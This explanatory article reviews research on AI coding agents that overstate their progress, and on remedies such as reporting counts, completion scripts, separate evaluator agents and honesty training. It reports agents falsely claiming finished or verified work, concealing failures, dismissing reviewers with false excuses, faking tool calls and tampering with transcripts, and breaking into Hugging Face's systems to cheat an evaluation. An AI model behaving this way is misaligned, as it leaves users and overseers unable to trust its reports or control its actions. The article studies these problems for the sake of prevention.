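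A much simpler program, which used word frequencies to predict which runs were false successes, did better than the judges. When limited to flagging 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse. Its verdict also changed in 20% of cases in a similar rewriting test. It could help a company decide which transcripts to read first, but it can't establish that a report is false.

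These judges were older than the model behind FaithDetector, and they gave one verdict on the whole task instead of checking each claim. The two tests differ too much for their scores to be compared, but together they suggest that an evaluator should require the judge to cite the command output for every verdict. Access to the logs is necessary, though not enough. In one of the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 told the user that it had read "the full service source" and listed the parts. It had never opened 59 of the 100 files, and the user could not have known this from the message.

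An LLM judge may also penalise honesty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, while human judges did not. An agent that wrote "I have not checked the remaining failures" might therefore score lower than one that confidently guessed at their cause.

The wording test needs a separate reader who can't see the logs. A reader who knows that the agent repaired only one test can't show how the word "tremendous" affects someone who doesn't know that. Language models are especially bad at setting such knowledge aside. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models what probability another person had in mind when using a word such as "probably". Seven interpreted the words much as people do, but the models' own knowledge of whether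 the statement was true swayed their answers more than it swayed people's.

A model that hasn't seen the logs might be a cheaper substitute for human readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) used three small models to rate how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100. It instructed them to ignore the facts and gave them examples to anchor their ratings to human perception. The same method could work for praise, but the evaluator would first have to compare the models' ratings with those of real users.

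That comparison matters because models can be easier to sway than people. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models the cancer abstracts, with and without spin, that Boutron had used with researchers. Spin had raised the researchers' ratings of the treatment's benefit by 0.71 points, and it raised every model's ratings by more. This included models that could usually recognise spin when asked to look for it, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which classified 97% of the abstracts correctly. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway. But an automated reader with this weakness would report more inflation than users experience.

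An evaluator can test these methods on reports of known quality before relying on them. Yang and colleagues suggest writing an overstated report, an accurate one and one so cautious that it hides real progress, all about the same work. The evaluator should give the work the same score each time while scoring the three reports differently.

The overcautious version is included because an agent could avoid every false claim by saying almost nothing. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had left out a chart button. An accurate report would mention the missing button and keep the rest of the claim. If the agent withdrew the whole claim, the user wouldn't learn about the tooltips it had added. FaithDetector would find nothing false in that overcautious report, but the wording measure should give it a negative score.

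## What makes progress reports more accurate?

A user can add an instruction to the prompt in a minute. Building checks that run outside the agent takes longer, and only a model's developer can change how it is trained. Researchers have tested a few of these remedies, mostly for their effect on false claims and undisclosed failures. Advice on tone comes from practitioners and rarely includes measurements.

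### Asking for the numbers

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what its report must contain: how many tests passed before and after the work, what still fails, which command produced the numbers, and what the agent has not checked. In the 200-test example, the report might then read:

> 81 of 200 tests pass, up from 80 when I started. The other 119 still fail. I ran the full suite with `pytest` after my last edit, and I didn't add, delete or skip any tests. The new pass comes from a fix to the date parser. I haven't looked at the remaining failures, so I don't know how long they will take to fix.

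The original message, "Tremendous progress! 81 of 200 tests now pass," gave no starting figure. A user who had forgotten that 80 tests were already passing could have thought the agent got all 81 to pass in that hour. If the report includes both numbers, the user can see the size of the gain however the agent describes it.

An agent should run its code after the last edit, before reporting that it works. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, identified nine final reports that were inconsistent with the record. In at least four of them, the agent said its code worked but had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

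Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that whenever an agent claims success, it should name the version it checked, the conditions of the check and the record that supports the claim, and then list what remains unverified. For the plugin that froze at startup, they would have had the agent report the 19-millisecond test against a stand-in and add that nobody had yet tried the real program. They also suggest that agents list established results and pending checks separately in notes for a later session. They have not tested whether such reports lead readers to better decisions.

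The best evidence that instructions help comes from Guo and colleagues' obstructed tasks, where telling agents not to guess and to report anything that went wrong greatly reduced concealment but did not end it. They also found that a fixed answer format made concealment more common, which suggests that templates can make reports less accurate. For example, a form with boxes only for test counts leaves an agent nowhere to mention that the test runner crashed.

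Asking agents for disclosure doesn't guarantee it. In a study of file reviews, Smyth and colleagues prompted every agent to explain how it had scoped its work, but four fifths of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

### Advice in Anthropic's guides

For long unsupervised runs, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests instructing the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before reporting progress, to state what it has not verified, and to include the output when tests fail. Anthropic claims that in its own testing the instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to elicit them.

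That would be a very large effect for three sentences of text, but Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't describe the tasks. Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. Someone could easily test the instruction independently by repeating those runs with and without it.

Even if the claim holds up, the instruction leaves the agent to judge its own evidence. The agent that reported "All clean" could have cited a tool result, but that result showed only that the check had run. The audit would also do little to prevent inflated wording. If one more test passes, an agent can cite that real test run to support a claim of "tremendous progress".

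The one relevant line on self-congratulation in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is a description of the latest Claude models, not an instruction to them. It credits them with "fact-based progress reports rather than self-celebratory updates". An earlier Anthropic guide used the same words about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which oversold its work in more than half of the SWE-chat sessions Transluce examined. The description and the finding could both be true, since a soberly worded report can be false. But the current guide also covers Opus 5, whose early testers complained of superlatives, so the problem of tone may not have gone away.

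A user who wants a plainer tone will have to write an instruction asking for it. Anthropic's general advice on formatting is to tell the model what to do instead of what to avoid, which suggests that "begin with the test counts before and after" may work better than "don't boast". Nobody seems to have compared the two instructions.

The earlier guide also contains a sample status file that an agent can carry from one session to the next. The file describes 200 tests, of which 150 pass, 25 fail and 25 have not been started, and the accompanying notes warn against removing tests. An agent that begins a session from those counts is less likely to inherit an exaggeration than one that begins from a summary, as the agents in the AI Village did.

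### Blocking completion until the tests pass

Some agent software can run a script whenever the agent tries to finish. The script runs the test suite, and if anything fails, it returns the output to the agent, which has to continue. The script doesn't read the agent's closing message, so a persuasive one has no effect. In an engineering post about long coding runs, Anthropic mentions a popular version of this idea, the "Ralph Wiggum" method, which uses scripts to keep an agent working in repeated cycles.

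The evidence for completion checks comes from practical experience and is mixed. Greenblatt let agents stop once they had printed a sentence vouching for their work, but the check failed because some agents printed the sentence when it was false. A script that runs the tests avoids that mistake but can miss problems the tests don't cover. Meiklejohn's agent would have passed such a check with a festival page that nobody could use. He kept adding automatic safeguards but logged more failures in the second week than in the first. He may have given the agent more to do, but the safeguards didn't end the problem.

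A strict script could also make matters worse. The agent in the 200-test example can't repair 119 tests in the time it has, so a script that requires every test to pass gives it no honest way to stop. It might keep working or start deleting tests. A better script would let the agent stop at any point, but would run a saved copy of the tests and add the counts to the report. The counts would then be correct, though the agent could still call the result tremendous. This design is a suggestion, and its effect hasn't been measured.

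The agent must not be able to modify the script or its log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

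### A separate evaluator

Tests can't settle whether a page looks good or an app is pleasant to use. For such work, Anthropic's engineering post recommends having a second agent judge what the first one builds. The developer who wrote it found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results.

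He found that a second agent was not stricter by default, since it was also a language model and tended to judge a language model's work generously. Early on, it would find a real problem, decide the problem was minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially. But he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the building agent critical of its own work. He made the evaluator more sceptical over several rounds of reading its logs, finding judgments he disagreed with, and rewriting its instructions.

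In the finished system, a planning agent turned a short request into a specification. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. One stage, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would and scored the result. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the builder received a list of faults.

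The developer gave this system and a single agent the same one-sentence request for the game-making program, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The larger system produced a game he could play, with some rough edges, but it cost more than 20 times as much to run.

This is one comparison, and the larger system also had a planner and far more computing time, so the evaluator's contribution is unknown. He judged the quality of the software and didn't measure the accuracy of the agents' reports. A builder whose evaluator lists the faults in its work has better information to report, but it could still leave them out.

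When Opus 4.6 came out, he dropped the separate stages and had the evaluator inspect the work once at the end. He concluded that the evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the new model could handle reliably alone. It still helped with work at the limit of the model's ability, which is also where users report the most overselling.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, uses AI reviewers too. He finds that they give a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work if he asks for criticism and tells them not to trust existing write-ups. On harder work he describes four recurring problems:

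- An agent that launches its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that lead to a much less serious review.
- Misleading write-ups sometimes convince a reviewer that the agent achieved something it didn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- Reviewers' ratings can have surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because runs that cheat and exaggerate accomplish less but look better.
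- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody has told them to look for it and described what form it might take.

The poor match between ratings and progress is a particular problem for a team that runs several agents on a task and keeps the result its reviewer likes best, because the team may be selecting the agent that exaggerated most. Greenblatt also saw agents dismiss a reviewer's findings by calling the missing work a documented limitation or by falsely claiming to be short of time, though they responded much more readily to a person.

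He gives no counts, but his observations fit the engineering post, since both describe reviewers that accept excuses. They also complicate Anthropic's advice in the Fable 5 guide, which is to have the agent verify its work with subagents that start from a fresh context, because these tend to do better than self-criticism. That may be right, but a person should write the subagents' instructions, and the reviewer should run the program before it reads the agent's account of it.

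### Training for accurate reports

Developers can also reward models for admitting failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company did this after its earlier model o3 had sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access, answering questions with broken tools, or describing a missing image. It rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do them.

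OpenAI then measured how often each model's response misrepresented its reasoning or its actions:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

In the coding tests, deception fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. These are the largest published improvements of any remedy here. However, the two models differ in many ways besides this training, and the tests closely resemble the situations OpenAI trained on.

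The improvement seems to weaken outside those situations. GPT-5 still usually hid the fact that a download tool was missing in Guo and colleagues' tests, and the later GPT-5.6 models nearly always misled the user about incomplete file reviews. Those reviews were tedious but possible, so a model that had learned to admit when a task was impossible might not have learned to admit when it skipped part of one. Smyth and colleagues suggest a related explanation. If a model always does the work it reports while it is being trained, the reward can't teach it the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished.

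Honesty training can transfer further in some cases. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then confess them. Those models became more likely to confess a hidden objective when questioned, even under pressure to conceal it. But a progress report needs to be accurate even when the user suspects nothing and doesn't question the agent.

### How large should the reward for honesty be?

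Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with small models in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). In one task, a model decides whether a program is correct. If it answers "correct", it earns a reward of *b* with no check, which stands in for a bug that the tests miss. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns *r* only if a checker confirms the failure.

Suppose the program does have a bug and the model finds a valid input with probability *p*. The honest answer then earns *pr* on average, and the bluff earns *b* every time. Honesty should survive training if

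*pr* / *b* > 1

With *p* = 0.7 and *b* = 1, *r* must be above about 1.43. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on logic problems, on code, and on school mathematics where the model could decline to answer. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty, which they defined as an honest verdict on 20% or fewer of the relevant items.

Tying the reward to a real check also mattered. In one logic task with the ratio at 0.95, honesty fell early in all four runs with a checker, then recovered and ended at 68% to 85%. In four other runs, honest answers earned the same average reward at the start, but the reward was given at random, and honesty collapsed in all four. The checker gave a model more reward as it got better at proving its answer, so the reward for honesty rose during training.

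But the reward for the honest answer can also be too high. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. A coding agent trained this way might report failures that don't exist.

The comparison with progress reports is loose, because these models judged programs supplied by the researchers, not their own work. Still, "everything works" resembles the unchecked answer, and "this test still fails" resembles the one a checker can confirm. A developer who wants agents to report remaining failures would have to make the reward for a confirmed failure large enough to compete with the reward for an unverified success, but not so large that agents start inventing failures.

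Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the report separately from the task in training as well as evaluation. They warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They haven't tested whether separate scoring improves honesty without slowing the work.

All of this training targets false statements. The best sign that a developer could also train away inflated praise comes from OpenAI's work on sycophancy. During training, OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and rewarded the less sycophantic ones. In early tests with real users, the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. OpenAI did not report whether the model also praised its own work less.

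### Is the enthusiasm harmless?

One could object that tone isn't worth this effort. If the count is right, a user who reads "Tremendous progress! 81 of 200 tests now pass" has the facts, and an experienced user may not even notice the word "tremendous". Some people also enjoy working with a cheerful assistant.

The objection is strongest when the report gives the counts before and after, because praise can then do little damage, and a team with limited time should fix false claims first. It is weaker when the numbers are missing or hard to interpret, which is common outside test suites. Yang and colleagues note that developers also use agents' summaries to decide what to inspect, so an upbeat summary could lead them to skip a check that a plain one would have prompted.

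Tone could change what people believe without changing how much they check. The health-news trials measured readers' estimates of a treatment's benefit, not how much they checked. The studies of coding sessions recorded what agents wrote and how users replied, but didn't vary the wording. An experimenter could give developers the same code change with one of two reports, identical except that one includes the words "Tremendous progress!", and record who reruns the tests and who finds a planted bug. Until there are such results, the claims that enthusiasm makes users careless and that it does no harm are both plausible but unproven.

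### Reports that undersell the work

A remedy for inflated reports can also make agents understate their success. *CodeActionBench* counts an "underclaim", a report of failure on an attempt that succeeded, as an error. Current agents seem to make mostly the opposite error, claiming success they didn't achieve. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, though, their true error rate could be as high as about one in seven.

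Prompts written to curb excessive updates can leave users with too little information. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.1 says the model may go quiet for minutes and then send a final message covering only its last step. Some earlier models gave updates so eagerly that developers added prompt instructions to hold everything for the end. Anthropic now advises removing those instructions and asking for a closing recap that a reader can understand without having seen the rest. Its instruction for Fable 5 is likewise to state finished and verified work plainly, "without hedging".

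In the 200-test example, "some improvement, but results are preliminary" would be as unhelpful to the user as "tremendous progress", because neither specifies what the agent repaired or how much remains.
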